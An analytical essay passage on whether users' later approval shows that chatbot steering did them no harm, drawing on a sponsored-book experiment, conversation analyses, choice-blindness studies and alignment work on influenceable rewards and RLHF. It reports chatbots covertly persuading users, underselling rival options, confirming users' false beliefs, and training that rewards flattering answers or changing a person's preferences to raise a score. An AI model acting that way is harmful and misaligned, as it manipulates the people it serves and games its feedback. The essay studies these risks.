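Few steering experiments have let people reconsider their choices once they knew what had happened, but Salvi and colleagues' book experiment did. Each reader picked a book and then decided whether to keep it or take a dollar instead. The researchers then explained the experiment to everyone, named the sponsored books, and let readers choose between the book and the dollar again.

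### Five ways to offer the same books

The participants were Americans who read ebooks on at least one or two days in a typical week, which ruled out about 65% of applicants. They browsed well-liked books from the 2010s and 2020s, priced between $3 and $10, and expected to receive the one they chose. The researchers divided them into five groups of about 400.

One group used a search page that showed ten results at a time, with two sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot that showed five books for each request, one of them sponsored. The neutral chatbot put the sponsored book first but used the catalogue's descriptions. The persuading chatbot was told to argue for the sponsored book and never mention sponsorship. The labelled chatbot argued just as hard, but participants got a warning beforehand and saw "Sponsored" next to the book. The subtle chatbot was told to persuade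 people without their noticing.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Labelled chatbot | 55.5% | 39.9% |
| Subtle chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% |

One book in five was sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. People using the search page did so only slightly more often than that, while people using the persuading chatbot did so nearly three times as often as those using the search page. The researchers found no clear differences between the five models they used.

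The warning and the label made little difference. The labelled chatbot's rate was 5.7 points lower than the persuading chatbot's, but that gap could be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4. Labels may do some good, but they clearly did not bring people back to choosing as they did on the search page. The label also did little to change what the chatbot wrote, and the chatbot sometimes even presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

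About 60% of people in the labelled group said they had noticed no bias, although the researchers had told them that the chatbot would promote some books. Some of them may have seen the labels but considered them ordinary advertising, not bias, so more people probably knew about the promotion than reported bias. Without labels, fewer than a quarter noticed anything. Those who noticed the persuading chatbot's bias were usually right about its direction, since on average 80% of the books they named were sponsored. If people who noticed nothing are counted as zero, the average is 17.9% for the persuading chatbot and 9.5% for the subtle one.

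Underselling the other books predicted the chatbots' success better than praising the sponsored one. Readers were 21 percentage points more likely to choose the sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats only to the others than when it treated all the books alike. The difference was 19 points when it described only the others flatly, and 12 points when it linked only the sponsored book to the reader's tastes. The subtle chatbot described the books in much more equal detail, which probably explains part of why it succeeded less often.

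This matters for regret because a reader can check praise by reading the book. If the chatbot called a thriller unforgettable and she soon forgot it, she knows the praise was wrong. But if one dull sentence from the chatbot put her off a better novel, she will probably never read it or find out that she would have preferred it.

### How many readers kept their book

The researchers settled on $1 after a pilot in which almost everyone took $2 instead of the book. At $1, about 35% kept the book, which left room for that share to rise or fall.

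| Group | Readers | Kept the book before debriefing | Kept it after | Changed from book to dollar | Changed from dollar to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 402 | 33.1% | 31.8% | 10 | 5 |
| Neutral chatbot | 403 | 30.3% | 27.0% | 14 | 1 |
| Persuading chatbot | 404 | 37.6% | 32.4% | 26 | 5 |
| Labelled chatbot | 400 | 38.8% | 33.8% | 23 | 3 |
| Subtle chatbot | 403 | 38.2% | 33.0% | 24 | 3 |

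Before the debriefing, people who had talked to a persuading chatbot kept their books a few percentage points more often than everyone else, but the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance.

After the debriefing, the rate fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups whose chatbot had argued for a book. That is a share of all readers, most of whom had already taken the dollar, so the drop is larger as a proportion of those who had kept their book. If 35 readers in 100 keep their book at first and 30 keep it afterwards, the number of keepers falls by one in seven.

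The exact counts for the persuading chatbot give nearly the same result. At first, 152 of its 404 readers kept their book. After the debriefing, 26 of them switched to the dollar, while 5 others switched from the dollar to the book. The number keeping the book therefore fell by 21, or 14%, to 131. Of the 152 who had first kept their book, about one in six (26) gave it up.

With the search page, the number of people who kept their choice fell by only 5 out of 133. With the neutral chatbot, it fell by 13 out of 122, or about one in nine, even though that chatbot had described every book in the same tone. This drop was smaller than the persuading chatbot's, but the difference could be due to chance. People may therefore have been reacting partly to learning that a chatbot had promoted anything at all, and not only to its arguments.

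It is also puzzling that as many people changed their minds in the labelled group as in the other persuasion groups, since the labels had already shown them which books the chatbot was promoting. Salvi and colleagues suggest that these participants learned more from the debriefing than from the labels, because it presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI. Participants may also have taken the debriefing to mean that they were expected to give up the book.

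### Why the same figures can reassure or worry

Salvi and colleagues read these results as "genuine conviction". People who had used the chatbot kept their books as often as people who had used the search page, and most of those who kept their books stood by their choice even after learning about the sponsorship. The two groups were also about equally confident that the book suited them, rating their confidence at roughly 3.8 out of 5. If the chatbot had merely pressured people into clicking on a book, they would presumably have swapped it for a dollar as soon as they could.

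But a sales pitch is meant to convince people. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so the chatbot would have promoted any of the other four just as warmly. A reader's conviction shows that the pitch worked, but not that the book suited her better than the others.

The test can also fail to detect a loss because the researchers never offered to swap a reader's book for one of the other four. Suppose a reader would pay $3 for the sponsored novel and, if the chatbot had described it fairly, $6 for another on the list. She keeps the sponsored novel before and after the debriefing because it is worth more to her than the $1. But the steering left her with a book worth $3 less to her than the other one.

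Many readers cared little about their book in the first place. More than 60% of every group preferred a dollar to their book, though the catalogue's average price was $7.40. The same people had said they were likely to read the book within a month, with averages above 4 out of 5 in every group. Some may have taken the dollar because they expected to find the book at a library, but what people say about a choice evidently predicts poorly what they will give up for it.

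The keep rates also combine people the chatbot steered with people it did not. Compared with the search page, the persuading chatbot moved about 390 of every 1,000 readers to a sponsored book. If the other 610 kept their books at the search page's rate of 33.1%, that would be 202 people. In the whole persuading-chatbot group, 376 of every 1,000 kept their books, so the remaining 174 would come from the 390 who were moved, a keep rate of 45%.

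That would support the reassuring reading, but the estimate is very uncertain. The overall keep rate was 4.6 points higher with the persuading chatbot than with the search page, with a margin of error from about 5 points lower to 14 points higher. Under the same assumption, the keep rate among steered readers could be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 70%, so they may have been keener on their books than other people or much less keen.

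Everyone also decided within minutes, before reading a page, so "keeping" a book in this experiment was a judgement about a description that the chatbot had largely written. The researchers later found that they could not deliver the ebooks, so they paid people who had kept a book its price and encouraged them to buy it. This did not affect the choices, because the problem arose only after the data had been collected.

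The results are therefore good evidence that most shoppers do not feel cheated by steering, even when they learn about it, but much weaker evidence that the shoppers lost nothing.

### Following advice without feeling better

Luettgau and colleagues provide the best evidence on what happens in the weeks after a chatbot advises people about their own lives. Most of their British participants discussed a problem of their own with GPT-4o, while a comparison group talked to it about hobbies. The researchers contacted everyone again two to three weeks later, and about 95% replied.

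Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies, where the advice might be no more demanding than trying a new recipe. The 16-point difference suggests that people took the advice about their problems seriously, but the high figure for hobbies suggests that it is easy to say you followed advice. The researchers had no independent record of what people did.

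People did not seem to become more cautious when more was at stake. Luettgau and colleagues used another language model to judge how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was. More than 60% of people followed even high-stakes advice. People with the most severe problems were the least likely to follow the advice, but 62% of them still did.

The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and satisfaction with life into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had chatted about hobbies, perhaps because problems are less pleasant to think about. Two to three weeks later, the difference had gone. Between 6% and 8% of each group had become noticeably more anxious or depressed, with no clear difference between the two topics.

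When asked whether the advice had helped them feel better, people who followed it gave answers about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who ignored it. But the gap was just as large for advice about hobbies. It may come from the kind of person who follows advice, since someone with the energy to act on a suggestion may already be improving.

None of this is evidence of regret. A woman who takes the chatbot's advice and finally talks to her brother about their mother's care may be glad she did without being happier in general, and a broad well-being score could easily miss that. The comparison was also with another chatbot conversation, rather than with a talk with a friend or no conversation at all, so it's possible that both conversations helped a little or that neither did.

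Three-quarters of the participants followed the chatbot's advice but gained no lasting advantage over people who had talked about their hobbies, so the fact that most people follow a chatbot's advice doesn't show that it was good for them. The conditions were unusually safe, because the researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them and no seller had an interest in the outcome.

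### Regret in real conversations

Ordinary conversations put relationships and reputations at risk, which experiments can't easily do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values. The researchers chose these dangers because each can lead people to do things they later regret.

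Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 cases daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600, users had apparently acted against their own values. In one cluster of about 50 such conversations, people had sent messages that the chatbot had written or coached them through, usually to a romantic interest, an ex-partner or a relative. Some of the recipients blocked them or broke off contact. Users came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".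 These phrases come from automated summaries that protect users' privacy, so they may not be the users' exact words.

In about one in 2,100 conversations (0.048%), users had come to believe something false with the chatbot's encouragement. A cluster of about 50 included people who believed that the police or intelligence services were watching them, or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. Some ended relationships, sent angry messages or prepared public announcements as a result. Most of them expressed no regret, and some thanked the chatbot for opening their eyes.

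The way the researchers found cases partly explains why people seem to regret bad messages but not false beliefs. The researchers could not see users' values, so an expression of regret was one of their main signs that someone had acted against those values. A man who sent a chatbot's message to his ex-wife and was pleased with her reply would not be counted, and neither would one who regretted sending it but never told the chatbot. We therefore can't use the figures to work out what share of people regret sending such messages.

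For false beliefs, the researchers had other evidence, such as someone acting on a conspiracy that the chatbot had confirmed, so the lack of regret in these cases is more informative. The lack of regret probably has to do with what users find out afterwards. Someone who sends a clumsy message may learn within an hour, from the other person's anger, that it was a mistake. But someone who thinks her neighbours are spying on her may take their ordinary behaviour, and even their surprise at being accused, as further proof.

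Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of thumbs up was above average for conversations with at least a moderate risk, and also for those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted against their values.

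So users tended to approve of advice they had not yet acted on, and disapproved mainly after seeing it go wrong. But the ratings don't come from a controlled comparison, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Most people never rate a conversation, and those who do may be unusually pleased or upset. Someone in a crisis may also give a thumbs up because the chatbot was kind, regardless of what she thinks of its advice.

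### What shoppers say in surveys

Asking shoppers is the obvious way to find out whether they regret following a chatbot's advice. Several companies have surveyed shoppers about AI, but most of the questions were about the tools rather than what people bought.

The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 846 American consumers in November and December 2025. Among those who had used AI for a recent purchase, 62% said that its information had turned out to be a waste of time, and 54% said they had needed to double-check everything. People could give either answer and still be happy with what they bought.

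Forsta's *2026 retail consumer study* had more positive results. Forsta, which sells customer research software, surveyed 1,000 American consumers and found that 69% of shoppers were satisfied with shopping with AI and 58% had bought something on its recommendation. Home of Direct Commerce's *7 in 10 consumers give up on AI shopping tools* reports a more negative finding from a survey of 2,000 British and American consumers. Of those who had received irrelevant suggestions, 69% had given up on an AI assistant and searched elsewhere. Nosto, which commissioned that survey, sells shopping technology to retailers and so has an interest in persuading them that bad recommendations lose them sales.

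A survey by SmartCustomer comes closest to asking about regret. *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, 2026) reports that some respondents regretted following AI's advice. But some shoppers also regret following advice from friends, salespeople and magazines. To show that chatbots make regret more likely, researchers would need to compare regret among people who bought similar things with and without a chatbot's advice. Even then, the two groups might differ in other ways, because people may use chatbots mainly for purchases they find difficult.

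If a shop used a chatbot like the subtle one, most of its customers would answer a survey without knowing that the chatbot had steered them or what it had left out.

### A finer measure of regret

Health researchers face a similar problem when patients must choose between treatments, and they often use the Decision Regret Scale, which Jamie Brehaut and colleagues published in 2003. It asks people how strongly they agree or disagree with five statements about a particular past decision: it was right, they regret it, they would make the same choice again, it did them a lot of harm, and it was wise.

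Each answer gets between 1 point for the least regret and 5 for the most. Strong agreement therefore earns 1 point on whether the decision was right but 5 on whether it did harm. The final score runs from 0 to 100:

Regret score = 25 × (average of the five answers − 1)

Suppose a phone company's assistant has steered a customer to the unlimited plan, and she answers the questions after three bills. She agrees that her decision was right (2 points) but isn't sure whether she regrets it (3). She would not choose the plan again (4). She strongly disagrees that it did her a lot of harm (1) and has no view on whether it was wise (3). Her average is 2.6. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 25 gives a score of 40.

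A company that only counted cancellations would count her as a satisfied customer. The scale would record her doubts, and her answer about choosing the plan again would show where they lie. The same questions could show whether the readers who kept a sponsored book were glad to keep it or just thought it was worth more than a dollar. Researchers could also use them for a job, a novel or a message to an ex-partner, since the questions are the same for any decision, although a score of 40 would not mean the same thing in each case.

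Researchers would need to publish more than the average regret score. An average of 15 out of 100 could mean that everyone scored 15, or that 85 people in 100 had no regret and the other 15 had the maximum score. The second result would be far more worrying for a chatbot that gives advice about careers or marriages.

The scale can't remove every ambiguity. A patient who had a rare, unpredictable complication may say that her operation did her a lot of harm, but that is closer to disappointment than to regret in the sense used here. The statements are also about the decision, not how someone influenced it, so a reader who loves her novel but resents the bookshop would probably score low. And people can answer only from what they know, so the woman who believes her neighbours are spying on her might well score 0.

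At least one chatbot trial has measured regret. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another knew participants' answers to a long personal questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. Neither personalised version led to clearly more regret about sharing information or about decisions during the study. This is mildly reassuring about personalisation, but everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether chatbot advice leads to more regret than advice from other people or no advice.

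A better test would combine the scale with a debriefing. A phone company could randomly assign new customers to an assistant told to favour the unlimited plan or to one without that instruction, and ask both groups about regret after their third bill. It could then tell everyone what the other plans would have cost them and what instructions their assistant had, ask about regret again, and let them switch for free. If the steered customers became much more regretful only then, their earlier contentment would have depended on not knowing these facts. If they remained as content as the others and few of them switched, the company could fairly say they stood by their choice, although someone who objects to manipulation might still think the company had wronged them.

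## What later approval can and cannot prove

Suppose a phone company told customers everything about how it had steered them to the unlimited plan, and they still approved of the plan. That would count in the plan's favour, but the same customers might have approved of another plan just as much if steered to it. People tend to defend a choice because they believe they made it. A conversation can also change what someone values, so she later judges her choice by standards the conversation helped create.

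### Defending a choice nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. For three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

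Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including those who said afterwards that something had been wrong raises the figure to at most 26%. People with unlimited time noticed more but still missed most swaps, and swaps between very different faces were no easier to spot than swaps between similar ones.

Most participants explained a choice they had not made. Their explanations were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the wrong face, such as its dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others drew on their reasons for the original choice, praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

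Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, let shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched the containers and asked them to try their choice again. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when one jam was cinnamon-apple and the other bitter grapefruit. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, reversed two of people's answers to a survey on moral questions. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and they often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. So when a customer explains fluently why a plan suits her, she may be giving reasons she found after choosing it.

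Believing that they made a choice can also affect what people choose next. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people did the face task and then chose again from the same pairs, this time with no swaps. If the experimenter had handed them the photograph they chose, they picked their original choice again 93% of the time. That fell to 57% after a swap, and to 44% after a swap they had not noticed. The 57% is the fairer figure, because people may have missed swaps mainly between faces they felt little about.

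Psychologists had long believed that people come to like what they choose, but much of the older evidence had a flaw. In a typical experiment, people rated some paintings, chose between two they had rated similarly, and rated them all again. The chosen painting's rating usually rose. But when Chen and Risen asked people to rate the paintings twice before choosing, the rating of the painting they later chose still rose. This can happen because ratings are imprecise and a choice partly reveals what the person liked all along. The card trick largely avoids this problem because the experimenter decides which face people think they chose.

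*I Choose, Therefore I Like* (2013) describes an experiment by Sharot and colleagues in which people's picks were actually random. People came to like their pick more if they thought they had made it themselves, but not if they thought a computer had. If shoppers react the same way, a chatbot that steers them without their noticing could get more approval than one that openly chooses for them. But the effect is small at best, and *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* (2017) found no sign of it among 44 people.

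### How well the findings hold up

In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), Taya, Gupta and colleagues repeated the face task on a computer with 32 people in Singapore, who noticed 17% of the swaps at once. The researchers later told them that the computer had swapped faces for one of two groups, and 81% placed themselves in that group. Some were probably guessing, but others may have noticed earlier and kept quiet, so counting only immediate detections may overstate how common choice blindness is.

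Taya and colleagues also point out that in the earlier experiments people always rated the face they had supposedly chosen before the other one, which might have raised its score. When they fixed this, a swap still weakened people's preference for their original choice, but on average they continued to prefer it. About two weeks later, the effect was gone. Explaining a genuine choice also made people like it more for a while. A company that asks customers why they chose a plan, and then how much they like it, may therefore get flattering answers.

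Results for deeper commitments are mixed. In the Argentine study *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), people noticed 40% of the altered political answers they had to justify, and nobody who had named a preferred presidential candidate switched. But in 2018, Strandberg and colleagues reported lasting changes in political attitudes.

None of these experiments involved a chatbot, and a customer steered by one really did make the choice she defends. The experiments show that people can approve of an option because they believe they chose it, but they don't show how much of a customer's approval comes from that belief.

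### Memory on the side of the choice

*Choice-Supportive Misremembering* (Lind, Visentini and colleagues, 2017) reviews evidence that people misremember facts in ways that favour the option they chose or count against the others. After choosing between two flats, for example, people tend to remember good features as belonging to the one they chose and bad features as belonging to the other. In one experiment, Henkel and Mather misled participants about which option they had picked a week earlier. The participants' memories then favoured the option they wrongly believed they had chosen, so the bias seems to arise when people remember rather than when they choose.

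Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson (2015), in *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task*, tested 37 students with the face task. The students noticed 63% of swaps, far more than in the original experiment. They recognised faces about equally well whether or not they had noticed a swap, so they had evidently looked at the photographs even when they missed one. But after an unnoticed swap, only 44% of their answers about whether they had chosen a face were correct, compared with 78% when there had been no swap. Pärnamets and colleagues cite another study in which false feedback did not affect people's memory of how they had rated faces.

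A customer who chose an unlimited phone plan over a cheaper one in April may remember mostly the unlimited plan's good points and the cheaper plan's bad ones by July. Her approval would be sincere but based on a distorted memory. Rereading the original conversation could correct some of the distortion, but it wouldn't show her what the chatbot left out.

### When the conversation changes the judge

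Even a customer with a perfect memory may judge her choice by values that have changed since she made it. Suppose a graduate is deciding between a job at a bank and training as a nurse. Before she talks to a chatbot, she values the bank job at 4 and nursing at 6. The chatbot persuades her to take the bank job, and a year later her values have changed. They would also have changed if she had gone into nursing without the chatbot's advice.

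| | Value of bank job | Value of nursing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 4 | 6 |
| A year after the chatbot steers her to the bank | 7 | 5 |
| A year after she chooses nursing unsteered | 4 | 7 |

If she takes the advice and works at the bank, she prefers banking to nursing by 2 points and is glad she listened. If she had become a nurse, she would have preferred nursing by 3 points and been glad she never heard the advice. She would approve of her choice and rate her own job a 7 in both cases, so her approval cannot show which job she should have taken.

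That she would prefer nursing by more doesn't prove it is the better choice, because a preference can also grow when someone comes to think less of the alternative. If a year at the bank had made her despise nursing and value it at 1, she would prefer banking by 6 points without enjoying her work any more than before.

The philosopher Jon Elster studied this kind of change in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called preferences adaptive when people unconsciously adjust them to what they can have. He asked why a good society should be measured by how well it satisfies people's wants if their circumstances have shaped those wants. The graduate's opinion of nursing may have dropped from 6 to 5 because she could no longer easily become a nurse, or because she learned about the night shifts from a friend. One way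 to tell is to offer her a training place again. If her opinion recovers at once, the drop was probably sour grapes, because the night shifts would still count against nursing.

Some choices change people much more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes experiences, such as falling in love for the first time, that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and change their core preferences. In her talk *The Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. All your friends and relatives have already done it and say it is the best thing ever. Their enthusiasm doesn't settle whether you should do it too, because becoming vampires may have changed what they enjoy.

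In a 2025 article, Paul and Sunstein accept that the "as judged by themselves" standard doesn't settle this case, just as it didn't settle the case of Mary's insurance plan. They suggest that looking at welfare directly might still give an answer, despite doubts about whether such different lives can be compared.

Sugden thinks the problem extends to ordinary decisions. On his account, people's preferences depend on the context in which they choose, and a nudge changes that context rather than replacing an old preference with a new one. Thomas, the patient who agrees to an operation when his doctor stresses its benefits, might read a website about its risks just before surgery and wish he had refused. His judgement changes with what he has just read, so the doctor can't use it to decide how to present the operation. If Sugden is right about the graduate too, she may give banking a 7 only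 while she is surrounded by bankers.

Sugden also doesn't think it helps to ask what a fully informed, unbiased Thomas would want, because psychology gives no reason to believe people have such stable preferences underneath their changeable ones.

### Giving past and future selves a share

An obvious fix is to ask people what they prefer both before and after the conversation. The graduate prefers nursing beforehand, so steering her to the bank would fail this test. Pettigrew (2023) supports asking twice in *Nudging for changing selves*, but argues that the usual way of doing it can still fail badly.

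He first criticizes asking people only afterwards whether they approve, because this resembles what the philosopher Elizabeth Harman calls "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. Such reasoning may give someone a good reason to go for a run on a cold night. But in a case he adapts from Harman, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love her child and be glad she had that child and not another, but this is a poor reason not to wait.

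In another of Pettigrew's cases, asking for approval before the choice as well as after it doesn't help. A man is deciding whether to adopt a child. He currently values being a parent at 128 and remaining childless at 120. If he adopts, his values will change, and he will value being a parent at only 12 and being childless at 8. He would approve of adopting both before and after, but he would end up with a life he values at 12. If he remained childless, he would have a slight regret but a life he values at 120.

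Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves and to average their opinions of each possible life. With one present and one future self, and a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for the present self:

Value of an option = *w* × (its value to her now) + (1 − *w*) × (its value to her after choosing it)

Suppose the man gives his present self three times the weight of his future self, so *w* is ¾. Adoption scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, and staying childless scores 120. Pettigrew allows a nudge only if the person would approve of it on these averages both before and after, so nudging him to adopt would be wrong.

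His method can also rank the graduate's options. With the same weights, banking scores ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 7 = 4.75, and nursing scores ¾ × 6 + ¼ × 7 = 6.25. Both future selves are equally satisfied, so nursing wins as long as the present self's preference gets any weight. This assumes that the banker's 7 and the nurse's 7 represent the same level of satisfaction, which is hard to check.

The method can also justify steering that she would now resist. If a year at the bank would raise its value to 14, banking would score 6.5, more than nursing. Pettigrew accepts this kind of result. In another adoption case, a woman currently values parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 12, but would value parenthood at 128 once she had a child. With *w* at ¾, parenthood scores 38 and childlessness 12. Parenthood would still score higher if she gave her present self 96% of the weight. Someone who fears manipulation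 could object that the method rewards whoever can make people most enthusiastic about what they chose.

Part of Pettigrew's answer is that people owe nothing to a future self whose values they find morally abhorrent. He also requires the nudger to know how much weight the person gives their future selves. Many people have never thought about this, and for them Pettigrew would allow a nudge only with strong evidence that they would choose weights that favoured it. Otherwise a government could shape its citizens' goals, which he compares to party propaganda in schools. He suggests that the same objection may apply to anyone with great power over a person's life. A company that advises millions of people through one chatbot might have such power.

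### A machine that can change its own score

A designer who wants a chatbot to serve its user has to tell it whose values to serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how hard this is with a mathematical model. At each step, the AI takes an action, which may change both the person's situation and the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state of mind has its own way of scoring what happens. If *s* is the situation, *a* the AI's action and *θ* the state of mind that does the scoring, then:

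Total score = sum over all steps of *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*s*, *a*, next *s*)

In ordinary models of this kind, *θ* never changes. If *θ* can change, the designer must decide which *θ* to use at each step, and the AI may be able to raise its score by changing the person.

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing, and each step's score is Bob's opinion of it at that moment. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores 100. Doing nothing scores 0. The total is 0 after two theories and 100 after three, so an AI that maximizes the total will convert Bob whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

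Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for scoring an AI's actions:

| Whose values count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI converts Bob, because his later approval outweighs his first objection |
| The person's at the end | The AI may influence the person in any way that the final self approves of |
| The person's at the start | The AI holds the person to old values, even unhealthy ones |
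| Those the person would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help the person develop better values, and may still influence them in unwanted ways |
| The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves the development of those values unchanged | Often the AI can do nothing |
| The person's at each moment, with the AI looking only one step ahead | The AI can still offer clickbait, and it can't plan useful help |
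| One set that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
| All those the person could come to have, each of which must rate the AI no worse than inaction | Often the AI can do nothing |

The second standard is close to the endorsement test, and it ranks the graduate's careers equally because both end at 7. Nursing ranks higher under the third, but scoring by someone's original values can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that judged by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

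The last standard is the safest. It would stop the chatbot from steering the graduate to the bank, because her present values favour nursing. But it rules out any influence the person would object to in any state of mind they could reach, even if, like Bob's turn to conspiracy theories, it might never happen. For the same reason, it could stop a chatbot from helping a woman who wrongly believes her neighbours are spying on her, if she would now object to losing that belief. It also requires defining what counts as the AI doing nothing, which is hard for a chatbot because even a refusal to answer can influence someone.

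Bob's numbers could also describe someone who hates jazz but would come to love it after one concert. Most people would see nothing sinister in inviting that person to the concert. As Carroll and colleagues note, changing the story without changing the mathematics can make the same influence seem desirable. The numbers don't show whether the person learned something, was tricked or got used to something new.

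### When regret is the mistake

People can also regret good choices. Suppose one chatbot recommends jobs at firms with a 10% chance of failing within a year, and another recommends similar jobs at firms with a 20% chance, even though its users could have had the safer jobs. If people regret taking the job only when the firm fails, then out of 1,000 users of each chatbot, about 100 will regret good advice and about 800 will be content with bad advice. Researchers could tell which chatbot gives worse advice by comparing the two regret rates, but not from a single user's answer.

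In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), participants confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted when they had reached it by the wrong action, and the experience changed their later preferences. Similarly, a customer who discovers that a chatbot manipulated her into choosing a plan may reject it even if it suits her.

Researchers could measure this reaction by extending the experiment with two funds. The chatbot sometimes promoted the better fund, so they could tell investors who chose it about the chatbot's hidden instruction and let them switch. Anyone who then moved to the worse fund would be reacting to the deception or to lost trust, since their first choice had been right.

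### Better ways to ask

Asking people for their approval both before and after catches steering that they would have objected to at the start, but it also lets their early objections decide the matter even when they were badly informed. A man who is sure he doesn't need a doctor would have objected to the warning that later saved his life. Someone with no settled view may also make one up because a researcher asked. And as the unhappy adopter shows, a person can approve both times and still have a much worse life.

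Full disclosure rules out approval that depends on ignorance. Pettigrew would ask the phone customer whether she is glad the chatbot steered her, as well as whether she is glad of the plan, since some people would rather make their own mistakes. But disclosure can't undo a change in values. The graduate could learn everything about the chatbot and still honestly value banking at 7. The way researchers disclose the facts can also influence the answers. Once they knew that a group with swaps existed, most of Taya and colleagues' participants said they had been in it, and the debriefing in the book experiment may have prompted readers similarly.

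Comparing people a chatbot steered with similar people it didn't can show what the steering changed. If a chatbot talked 500 graduates into banking and another 500 chose without it, both groups might be equally glad of their choices. But if researchers asked everyone to rate both jobs, the steered group might favour banking by 2 points on average and the others nursing by 3. That difference would show that the chatbot had created a preference, but not that the preference was bad. The averages could also hide a few graduates whom banking suited far better. And parents, teachers and recruitment adverts would still have influenced the comparison group's choices.

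## Why training on user approval can produce advice people regret

Researchers can wait months before asking people about a choice, but companies that train chatbots usually collect opinions of an answer within minutes, before anyone has bought a recommended laptop or started a new job. A model trained on those opinions learns to write answers that look good at that moment.

### How ratings shape a chatbot's answers

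The standard method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. After many thousands of these comparisons, the company trains a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer people would pick. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Some companies have another language model compare the answers, or add users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

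Suppose a woman asks a shop's chatbot which of two exercise bikes is quiet enough for an upstairs flat. One costs $500 and has no published noise rating, and the other costs $700 and has a low one. The chatbot drafts two answers. The reassuring one says both bikes are quiet, so she can save $200. The careful one says nobody has published a noise rating for the cheaper bike, so the other is safer. Eight out of ten raters prefer the reassuring answer because it is cheerful and saves her money, and they can't check how loud the bike is. She buys the $500 bike, and her neighbours complain within a week.

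Reward models usually turn such votes into scores with this formula:

Share of raters who prefer answer A = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

A share of 80% means that the reassuring answer scores about 1.39 points higher. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give it. Companies usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If *β* is the strength of that penalty, training works towards this result:

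New odds of A over B = old odds × e^((score of A − score of B) / *β*)

If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer before training, the outcome depends on the penalty:

| Strength of the penalty (*β*) | Chance of the reassuring answer after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 0.25 | 99.6% |

With a weak penalty, nearly every user gets the answer that eight in ten raters liked, including users who would have agreed with the other two. But the formulas reinforce whichever answer raters prefer, flattering or not. If the shop had asked its raters a week after delivery, most of them would probably have preferred the careful answer, and the same training would have made the chatbot more careful.

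### Letting raters see what happened

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea directly in *RLHS*. They point out that people who rate advice as soon as they get it have to predict how it will turn out, and that the chatbot's words influence this prediction. A chatbot can therefore raise its rating by giving better advice or by making people expect too much.

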